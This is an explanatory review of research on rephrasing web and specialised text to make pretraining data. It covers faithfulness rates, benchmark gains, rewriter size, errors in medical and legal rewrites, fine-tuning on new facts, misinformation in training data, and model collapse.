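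In May 2026, the same researchers, Yu and Xiong, introduced SynPro, a method for developers who have only a small fraction of the text they need. Their paper, *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, combines rephrasing with reformatting, which turns a page into something like a question and answer. SynPro keeps the rewards for quality and faithfulness and adds one for text that the model in training has not yet learned from.

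A small judge model, trained on labels from Gemini, classified 96.1% of SynPro's reformatted texts as faithful to their sources. The table compares this rate with those of less faithful rewriters. A 400-million-parameter model was trained on each rewriter's output, and the table also gives its average accuracy on nine tests.

| Source of the added text | Reformatted texts judged faithful | Test accuracy |
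|---|---|---|
| None (original text repeated) | – | 46.8% |
| Rewriter with prompts only | 34.8% | 48.5% |
| Rewriter trained without the faithfulness reward | 55.0% | 48.5% |
| SynPro | 96.1% | 50.3% |

The 96.1% may be somewhat too high, because the same judge supplied the reward during training and the rewriter could have learned which errors the judge misses. Yu and Xiong also used a different program to compare the names in each reformatted text with those in its source. The score passed 80% for 76% of SynPro's texts and for 62% of those from the prompted rewriter. SynPro still did better, but by a much smaller margin than in the judge's scores.

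Nearly two-thirds of the reformatted texts in the second row were unfaithful, usually because the answer was wrong or unsupported. Surprisingly, adding them still worked better than repeating the original pages. Raising the faithful share to 55% made no difference to accuracy, though the ordinary rephrasings also moved further from their sources, which may have cancelled out a benefit. Only the full method, which was much more faithful, did clearly better.

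Among the individual tests, removing the faithfulness reward lowered the score most on a test of common sense, from 38.8% to 32.0%. Scores on two of the three science tests barely changed, at 61.6% against 61.2% on ARC-Easy and 85.7% against 85.4% on SciQ. This is also surprising, because one would expect invented facts to lower scores most on tests of knowledge.

### Why imperfect rewrites can help

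Part of the benefit comes from the style of the rewrite. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated more than a trillion tokens of rewrites and trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on different versions. Models trained on pages rewritten as maths problems, tables, lists of questions or tutorials averaged 14.3 to 15.3 on 12 tests, compared with 13.8 for a strong collection of ordinary web text. Wikipedia-style paraphrases, which restate a page in better prose and are closest to what most people mean by rephrasing, scored 13.1, lower than the ordinary web text.

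Some of these formats resemble the tests. The instruction for tables also required a question and answer about the table. With the best rewriter, this format added 18.7 points on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage. That gain alone raises the 12-test average by about 1.6 points. The same format lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how an everyday situation continues, from 9.3 to 7.7. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better training text with text that matches a benchmark's format.

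But style is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When DatologyAI's researchers increased the share of naturally conversational web text from about 4% to 50%, average accuracy rose only from 43.2% to 44.1%.

Cleaning up bad text also helps. Pieler and colleagues trained on equal parts original and rewritten text and gained 1.7 points on C4 and 3.7 on a rougher collection of German pages. They gained nothing on FineWeb-Edu, which its developers had already filtered for educational value. Filtering after rewriting is a less convincing explanation for the gains. RePro's method included this filtering, but Pieler and colleagues found that it made most of their rewritten collections worse. Such a filter mainly selects good writing, so a fluent page with a wrong date can pass it.

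Variety in rephrased text can matter more than correctness. Niklaus and colleagues compared 1,000 maths problems from each of two rewriters, Qwen3 and SmolLM2. All of Qwen3's texts had a separate problem and solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Models trained on SmolLM2's text nevertheless performed better. 115 of Qwen3's texts began with the same words, while the most common opening in SmolLM2's occurred only three times. Niklaus and colleagues attribute Qwen3's weaker result to this repetition. However, SmolLM2's own training had also included rewriting, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety.

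Finally, an unsupported addition may be true, like the ferry rewrite's claim about the Black Sea, and a model trained on it learns a correct fact. *BeyondWeb* tested unsupported additions in one experiment by keeping half of each paragraph and having Llama-3.1-8B invent a continuation. A model trained on the halves and the continuations scored 46.2%, the same as one trained on the complete original text and slightly better than one trained on the halves twice (45.5%).

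### What the benchmarks miss

Most of these tests cover common sense, school science and reading comprehension. The relevant facts appear on many pages, so an error on one page has little effect if others are right. A model that had never learned the ferry's capacity would lose no marks. Similarly, in the hospital study, rewrites that had lost many details still supported good predictions about patients' general condition.

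Mixing in original text makes the damage from rephrasing even harder to detect. In one of DatologyAI's experiments, adding summaries of web pages raised average accuracy from 45.5% to 46.7%. The other half of the training text contained the original pages. Omissions do little harm in such a mixture because the model can still learn the missing content from the originals.

Niklaus and colleagues compared training on rewritten text alone with training on a mixture of rewritten and original text. Training only on rewritten tutorials gave a score of 12.3, compared with 14.3 for the mixture. For maths problems, the two scores were almost equal, at 15.2 and 15.3. Adding the originals mainly restored performance on tests of everyday language and common sense, which suggests that rewriting had removed variety in the writing more than facts. Developers also keep original text to protect against model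 collapse, the decline that can occur when models train on other models' output.

Leaked test questions probably don't explain the gains, because Niklaus and colleagues found fewer overlaps with the tests in the rewritten text than in the original web text. A more serious gap is that most research on rewriting uses English text and tests designed around English, as noted in *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), a study of Portuguese.

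A higher benchmark score is good evidence that a set of rewrites is useful for training, but not that the rewrites are faithful. A better test of faithfulness would be to compare models trained only on the original pages with models trained only on the rewrites, using questions about details that each appear on only one page.

### Whether larger rewriters help

A rewriter can be too small, but beyond a few billion parameters extra size adds little to the training value of its output.

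| Rewriters | Parameters | Scores of the models trained on their output |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (Niklaus and colleagues) | 270 million, 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion | 13.8, 15.3, 15.1, 14.7, 14.8 |
| SmolLM2 (Niklaus and colleagues) | 135 million, 360 million, 1.7 billion | 12.7, 14.5, 15.9 |
| Llama 3 (*BeyondWeb*) | 1, 3 and 8 billion | 47.3, 48.8, 49.2 |

*Scores are comparable only within a row.*

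*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) also reports that rewrites from a 1-billion-parameter Llama could make the trained model worse, and that using a 70-billion-parameter rewriter instead of an 8-billion-parameter one did not significantly improve it. Pieler and colleagues found no clear trend with size among three Qwen2 models, and the largest, with 7 billion parameters, did worst. Complicated instructions may need a more capable rewriter. When Niklaus and colleagues asked Gemma 3 to plan before rewriting, the score was 13.7 with the 1-billion-parameter version and 14.6 with the 4-billion-parameter version.

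A model's general ability is a poor guide to how useful its rewrites will be as training text. Of the four rewriters that DatologyAI's researchers compared, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest benchmark score, 59.6%, but produced the most useful training text. This makes it less likely that rewrites help mainly by passing on the rewriter's knowledge.

These comparisons measure how useful the rewrites are for training, not how many claims they preserve or invent, so a larger rewriter could be considerably more faithful without affecting the scores. RePro comes closest to a direct comparison by counting key points. A rewriter with at most 4 billion parameters, trained to stay close to its source, omitted far fewer of them than a prompted model with 70 billion.

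## Training on rephrased text in specialised fields

Rephrased web pages can improve a general model even when they contain errors, partly because other pages state the same facts correctly. This protection is weaker in medicine, law and science. For example, only a few documents may describe a rare drug reaction, so an error in rephrasing one of them can change much of what a model learns about the reaction.

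### Why the same error rate can do more harm

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) estimated how often individual facts appear in a model's training text and compared these frequencies with the model's answers. The model recalled frequent facts more reliably than rare ones, and this pattern appeared early in training. Rare facts are therefore hard for a model to learn, and a rewriter makes them rarer when it drops one of their few mentions.

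Correct documents in the training data do not always stop a model from learning errors from incorrect ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained models on maths problems, each with correct and incorrect solutions. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution 59.0% of the time, and models with 3.5 to 26 million parameters did no better than chance. These models are far smaller than the ones people use.

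Small details also matter more in specialised texts. Changing "once a week" to "once a day" in a prescription alters only one word, but with some drugs it could kill the patient. Finding such an error takes someone who knows the field, whereas freelancers could check chatbot biographies against Wikipedia.

As an illustration of scale, suppose a developer rephrases 100,000 medical documents and each rewrite makes 200 claims. If the sources do not support 4% of the claims, roughly Mistral's rate on long hospital notes, the collection contains

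100,000 × 200 × 0.04 = 800,000

false or unsupported statements. Some will happen to be true. But an expert who spent one minute on each of the 20 million claims would need about 167 years of full-time work to find the rest.

A second illustration concerns omission. Suppose each mention of a fact has a 30% chance of surviving a rewrite, independently of the others. If the original documents state the fact three times, the chance that it vanishes entirely is

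(1 − 0.3)³ = 0.343

or about 34%. A fact with 30 mentions would vanish only about once in 44,000 cases. The 30% is close to Llama's recall on long hospital notes when it rewrote them whole. At Mistral's 72%, a fact with three mentions would vanish about 2% of the time.

Real losses are unlikely to be independent. The rewritten hospital notes, for example, tended to lose terms for medical devices, and a rewriter that often drops one kind of detail may drop all three mentions of a fact. In the extreme case where the mentions survive or disappear together, the fact is lost 70% of the time. Making several rewrites of each document helps if they lose different details. With ten independent rewrites, even a fact mentioned once would survive in at least one of them 97% of the time, although the developer would also get ten sets of unsupported claims.

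### Replacing source facts with familiar ones

A rewriter's own knowledge can also cause errors. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, tested whether models correct false statements in a text when the task is only to summarise it, rephrase it or answer questions about it. In their example, a student's essay calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period, and the model's summary describes him as Chinese, which is true but misreports the essay.

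One study replaced the names of people, places and other things in 1,000 Wikipedia texts, using two methods. The first represented a name as a list of numbers, added random noise and picked the word whose numbers were closest to the result, which might turn Einstein into Bohr. In the second, GPT-4o chose a plausible substitute of the same type. Eight models then rephrased the altered texts under an instruction to preserve the meaning. A program counted a harmful correction if the original name appeared in the output and the substitute did not.

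| Model | Names altered with random noise | Names altered by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.47% | 2.28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.37% | 2.75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.39% | 1.52% |
| o4-mini | 4.98% | 3.09% |
| o1 | 0.45% | 0.72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.44% | 2.19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.60% | 1.44% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.21% | 1.35% |

*Share of altered names that models changed back when rephrasing*

These rates are low partly because they include names that the rewrite did not mention in either form. For GPT-4o with random noise, such names were 46% of the total. Among the names it did mention, GPT-4o replaced the altered name with the original about 20% of the time. The summaries had similar overall rates, from 1.9% to 7.7% with random noise and from 1.5% to 3.5% with GPT-4o's substitutes.

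Li and colleagues conclude that larger models make more harmful corrections, presumably because they have learned more facts. The three Llama models support this, as does the comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The two reasoning models do not, since o4-mini made far more harmful corrections than o1. In question answering, models were given the altered text and had to choose between the original name and GPT-4o's substitute. Llama-3.2-1B chose the substitute 79% of the time and GPT-4.1 64%, but Llama-3.2-3B chose it more often than the smaller Llama, at 83%. The trend therefore holds within some model families but not in general.

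The model may have copied some of the restored names from other mentions in the text rather than recalling them from memory. In one check on GPT-4o's summaries, excluding names that occurred more than once lowered the rate in the first quarter of the documents from 4.39% to 1.67%. Repeated names are also more likely to be central to an article, which could itself make a correction more likely.

The study varied where the altered name appeared but not the length of the document, so it cannot show whether longer documents make the problem worse. In summaries, GPT-4o changed back 11.8% of names from the first quarter and 1.0% from the last, mostly because it seldom mentioned the later names. In rephrasing, it changed back 18.0% and 13.7%, or about 22% and 21% of the names it mentioned. If weakening attention to the source made a model fall back on stored knowledge, one would expect more replacement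 near the end. GPT-4o did not do this, but these Wikipedia texts may have been too short for the effect to appear. The study included no encoder-decoder model.

In this experiment the source was wrong and the correction was true. Documents that developers choose for training are usually right, so the danger there is that the rewriter treats a true but unusual statement as a mistake. For example, a case report might describe a child with a disease that normally affects old people, and a rewriter might make the patient an adult. Li and colleagues did not test for this kind of error, which would replace rare facts with more common ones. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) offers some evidence about when to expect it. The paper revisited earlier experiments in which models were more likely to ignore a statement in the prompt when its subject was common in their training text. It tested more models and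 found that the effect of frequency varied, and that the wording of the question could greatly change how much a model relied on memory.

Instructing GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to use only the given text roughly halved the corrections in their summaries. Such an instruction is easy to add to a rephrasing prompt, but about half of the corrections remained.

### Tests of rephrased text in medicine, science and law

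In medicine, the most direct test is still the one with hospital notes, which compared the same records before and after rewriting. Replacing the notes with rewrites lowered diagnosis-coding scores, while adding rewrites to the notes raised the scores slightly. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Signal Live?*, ran a similar comparison with French medical web pages. They work at Doctolib, a French health technology company, and wanted training text for small models that recognise medical terms and classify documents. These models only read text, and they train by predicting hidden words. They usually go over the same collection several times, so the researchers were concerned that the models would also see any invented content repeatedly.

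The rewriting method starts by discarding pages with too little medical content, because a model rewriting them might make some up. A language model then proposes a genre and an audience, such as a reference text for pharmacists, and rewrites the page for them. It removes non-medical filler and varies the style, sometimes imitating the abbreviated language of clinical notes. The instructions forbid inventing medical facts, values or names, except that the model replaces personal details with fictional ones to help with later work on removing such details from records.

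The researchers trained a new model on each version of 100,000 pages. Each model's score is roughly how often it beat the others across seven medical language tasks.

| Training text | Rewriter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages | None | 54.8 |
| Standard genre-and-audience rewriting | Qwen3.5-35B | 26.2 |
| Medical version of the method | Qwen3.5-35B | 95.2 |
| Medical version of the method | Qwen3.5-122B | 73.8 |
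| Medical version of the method | Gemma-4-26B | 71.4 |
| Medical version of the method | MedGemma-27B | 23.8 |
| Medical version of the method | GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 |

The same rewriter could make the training text much better or much worse than the originals, depending on the instructions. The comparison does not show how much the ban on invented facts helped, because the medical version also increased the density of medical terms and varied their contexts. MedGemma, which has medical training, did far worse as a rewriter than the general Gemma model of similar size.

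With a million pages, most of the advantage of using rewrites alone disappeared. A model trained on the original pages scored 54.0 and one trained on the Qwen rewrites scored 57.1, a difference well within the margin of error. Combining the two sets gave 65.1, and combining the rewrites with only the best original pages gave 77.8. The comparison did not include a model trained on the best original pages alone, so filtering may account for part of the gain from 65.1 to 77.8.

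The seven tasks involve finding medical terms in a text or sorting texts by topic. A model can recognise a drug's name without having learned its correct dose, so it could score well even if the rewrites got the doses wrong.

There is less evidence from science. *Climate-ModernBERT* (2026) trained models on academic, web and synthetic text about climate. The synthetic text helped the models sort documents into established categories but was less useful for tasks that required a finer understanding of commitments. On the Commitments & Actions test, adding both synthetic and web text to academic papers lowered the score from 71.8 to 67.1. Because both were added at once, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the synthetic text. Synthetic text also includes more than rephrased text, so the result is at best indirect evidence about rephrasing.

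*LegalOne* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models for Chinese law whose training text includes paraphrases of legal documents. A Qwen3 model wrote the paraphrases in several styles, and a program removed those whose overall meaning differed too much from the original. A paraphrase that changed "may" to "must", or a 30-day deadline to 60 days, could still be similar enough to pass. The models perform well on legal tasks, but they were also trained on original legal text, general text and worked reasoning, so their overall results don't isolate the effect of the paraphrases. There may be no published test that isolates this effect for law.

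### What models learn from unfamiliar facts

A model can also make mistakes about a specialised field even when its training text is correct. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library. On test questions similar to the training questions, about 82% of the model's answers were correct, although nearly half of those included extra details. Its answers averaged 86 words, compared with 48 for the expected answers.

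The researchers then tested the model on 39 function and parameter names from the library. For 23 of them, the purpose was clear from the name, as with "add_data". The model described 20 of these correctly but only 3 of the other 16. When asked to name the function for a given task, it succeeded for nine of the 23 names it had described correctly. When it had to pick the right name from a list of similar ones, it got only one of those nine right, so it had apparently been guessing the purposes from the names.

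The model is old and small, and the fine-tuning changed only about 1% of its parameters, so a current model would probably learn more. But the experiment shows why a test that resembles the training text can be misleading. It also shows that blaming a specialised model's errors on rephrased data requires a comparison with the same model trained on the originals.

New facts can also damage old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked Google's PaLM 2-S questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation, and sorted them by whether the model ever answered correctly. They fine-tuned it on different mixtures and tested it on other questions. It learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones, and as it learned them, its accuracy on the test fell roughly in a straight line. (In these studies,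 a hallucination is a wrong answer that conflicts with what the model previously knew, so there is no source document to be faithful to.)

The length of training made a large difference. A version trained only on unfamiliar facts still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had known best if training stopped at its best point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training questions. Stopping early avoids most of this damage, but mainly because the model has not yet learned most of the new facts, so it is little help to a developer who wants the model to learn them.

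In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found a way to reduce this conflict. They fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 familiar and 8,000 unfamiliar facts. Its accuracy on other facts it already knew reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unfamiliar ones. Accuracy stayed high when the training contained only familiar facts. When they added a penalty for moving too far from the predictions of an earlier copy of the model, it learned nearly as many new facts, and its accuracy fell by only about 2 points.

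Kaplan and colleagues also found that invented names that looked like real ones caused the model to forget facts about real places, while random codes caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. This could matter in medicine, where many drugs have similar names, but the researchers did not test medical terms.

Adding familiar material to the training text has had mixed results. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reduced factual hallucinations by adding a few known facts late in training. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), mixing old knowledge into the fine-tuning text only partly solved the problem.

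The new facts in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues were true, as were those in the first experiment by Kaplan and colleagues. A faithful rewrite of a specialised document could therefore cause the same forgetting, and a claim that a rewriter invents is likely to be unfamiliar too. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that models' wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tended to resemble the responses in unfamiliar training examples. Examples with confident, unsupported answers might thus train a model to guess, while examples that answer "I don't know" can train it to give that answer instead.

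These results apply most directly to fine-tuning on short questions. Developers mostly use rephrased documents earlier, in pretraining, when a model sees far more text and learns most of its facts.

### False medical text in training data

In a study published in Nature Medicine in 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training collection with medical misinformation. Models trained on this collection were more likely to repeat medical errors. They still did as well as uncorrupted models on the standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

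A 4% rate of unsupported claims in rephrased text can't be compared directly with the 0.001% figure, because the two measure different things. Someone who plants misinformation chooses harmful falsehoods and repeats them consistently, whereas rewriting errors are usually scattered. One rewrite may double a dose and another may halve a different one, so no single falsehood is repeated often. Many unsupported claims are also harmless or true. The experiment therefore can't show how much damage a given rate of rewriting errors would do.

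Rewriting errors resemble planted errors more closely when the rewriter keeps making the same mistake. If it always replaces an unusual treatment with the usual one, its errors agree with each other, as planted errors do. A developer would then need to know which errors recur as well as how many there are. Whether or not the errors recur, the benchmarks could miss them for the same reason they missed the planted ones.

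### Model collapse and the loss of rare content

If developers train each new model on the output of the last one, rare content can disappear over successive generations, a problem researchers call model collapse. Yarin Gal of Oxford, who co-wrote a 2024 study of it in Nature, explains in Communications of the ACM that any set of generated text is finite and may miss rare events by chance. The next model cannot learn an event that is missing from its training text.

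Suppose that one radiology report in 10,000 mentions a certain finding and that a model reproduces this rate perfectly. If it generates 10,000 reports, the chance that none of them mentions the finding is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

so the finding disappears 37% of the time in one generation, even though the model has made no mistake. Real models also tend to favour common wording and content, which speeds up the loss.

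He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, fine-tuned a model on real medical records, had it generate new ones, and used only those to train the next generation. Each generation started from the same original model, so any damage had to come from the training text. With 216,307 radiology reports, the vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200 by the fourth generation, and masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample. In a smaller collection of clinical notes, the number of different medical terms fell from 656 to 222.

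A larger model, Qwen3-8B, showed a different pattern on eye-clinic notes. Its vocabulary grew from 11,195 words to 37,456, but much of the new vocabulary was irrelevant, and terms for types of glaucoma became 78.5% less common. A simple measure of variety would count the larger vocabulary as an improvement. According to He and colleagues, the models' rate of false reassurance tripled to 40%, and doctors found the generated documentation clinically useless after two generations.

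Scientific text can lose variety in the same way. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) ran six rounds of training in which a small model summarised news, completed scientific abstracts or wrote stories. Its output became less varied on all three tasks, especially the more creative ones. News summaries are based on a human-written source, which probably limits the loss of variety.

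Rephrasing has the same advantage. A model that rewrites real records only has to keep a rare fracture that is already in the source, rather than generate one by chance. Gal also says that collapse is not a danger when developers use synthetic data only once, because it requires several steps that each depend on the last. The danger returns if rewrites replace the originals and later models rewrite or imitate those rewrites. Collapse also affects image generators and much simpler statistical models.

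### Whether keeping the originals prevents collapse

The main reply to the early work on model collapse is that developers normally keep their old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) tested both replacing the training data in each generation and adding the newly generated text to everything collected so far. When data accumulated, the error levelled off at a fairly low value instead of continuing to rise.

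When each generation of a basic statistical model trains only on the previous generation's output, every generation adds the same amount of error, so ten generations produce ten times as much error as one. If each generation instead trains on the original data and all earlier output, the added errors shrink in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and the total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first generation's error. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) shows that this limit holds for a range of statistical models.

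*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, because it proves that mixing in synthetic data generally leaves a model worse off unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. But it holds the total amount of data constant, so every synthetic example replaces a real one, and it counts any lasting loss of quality as collapse. *Position* (2025) argues that people use "collapse" to mean several different things, and it treats whether error grows without limit as a separate question. A mixture can be worse than the same amount of real data without getting steadily worse in every generation. For a hospital with a fixed number of real records, the useful comparison is between those records alone and the same records with rewrites added.

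A limit on average error does not guarantee that a model retains rare facts, because it could lose information about an unusual disease while its average error barely changed. Keeping the originals preserves every mention they contain, but rewrites will make up a growing share of the text as more are added. He and colleagues report that generating more synthetic records did not prevent collapse, while mixing in real ones and filtering for quality preserved diversity.

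This depends on knowing which records are original. He et al. cite figures showing that 31.5% of US hospitals were already using generative AI clinically. Notes written with its help enter patients' records like any others, so a developer who later keeps "the original notes" may be keeping text that a model generated.
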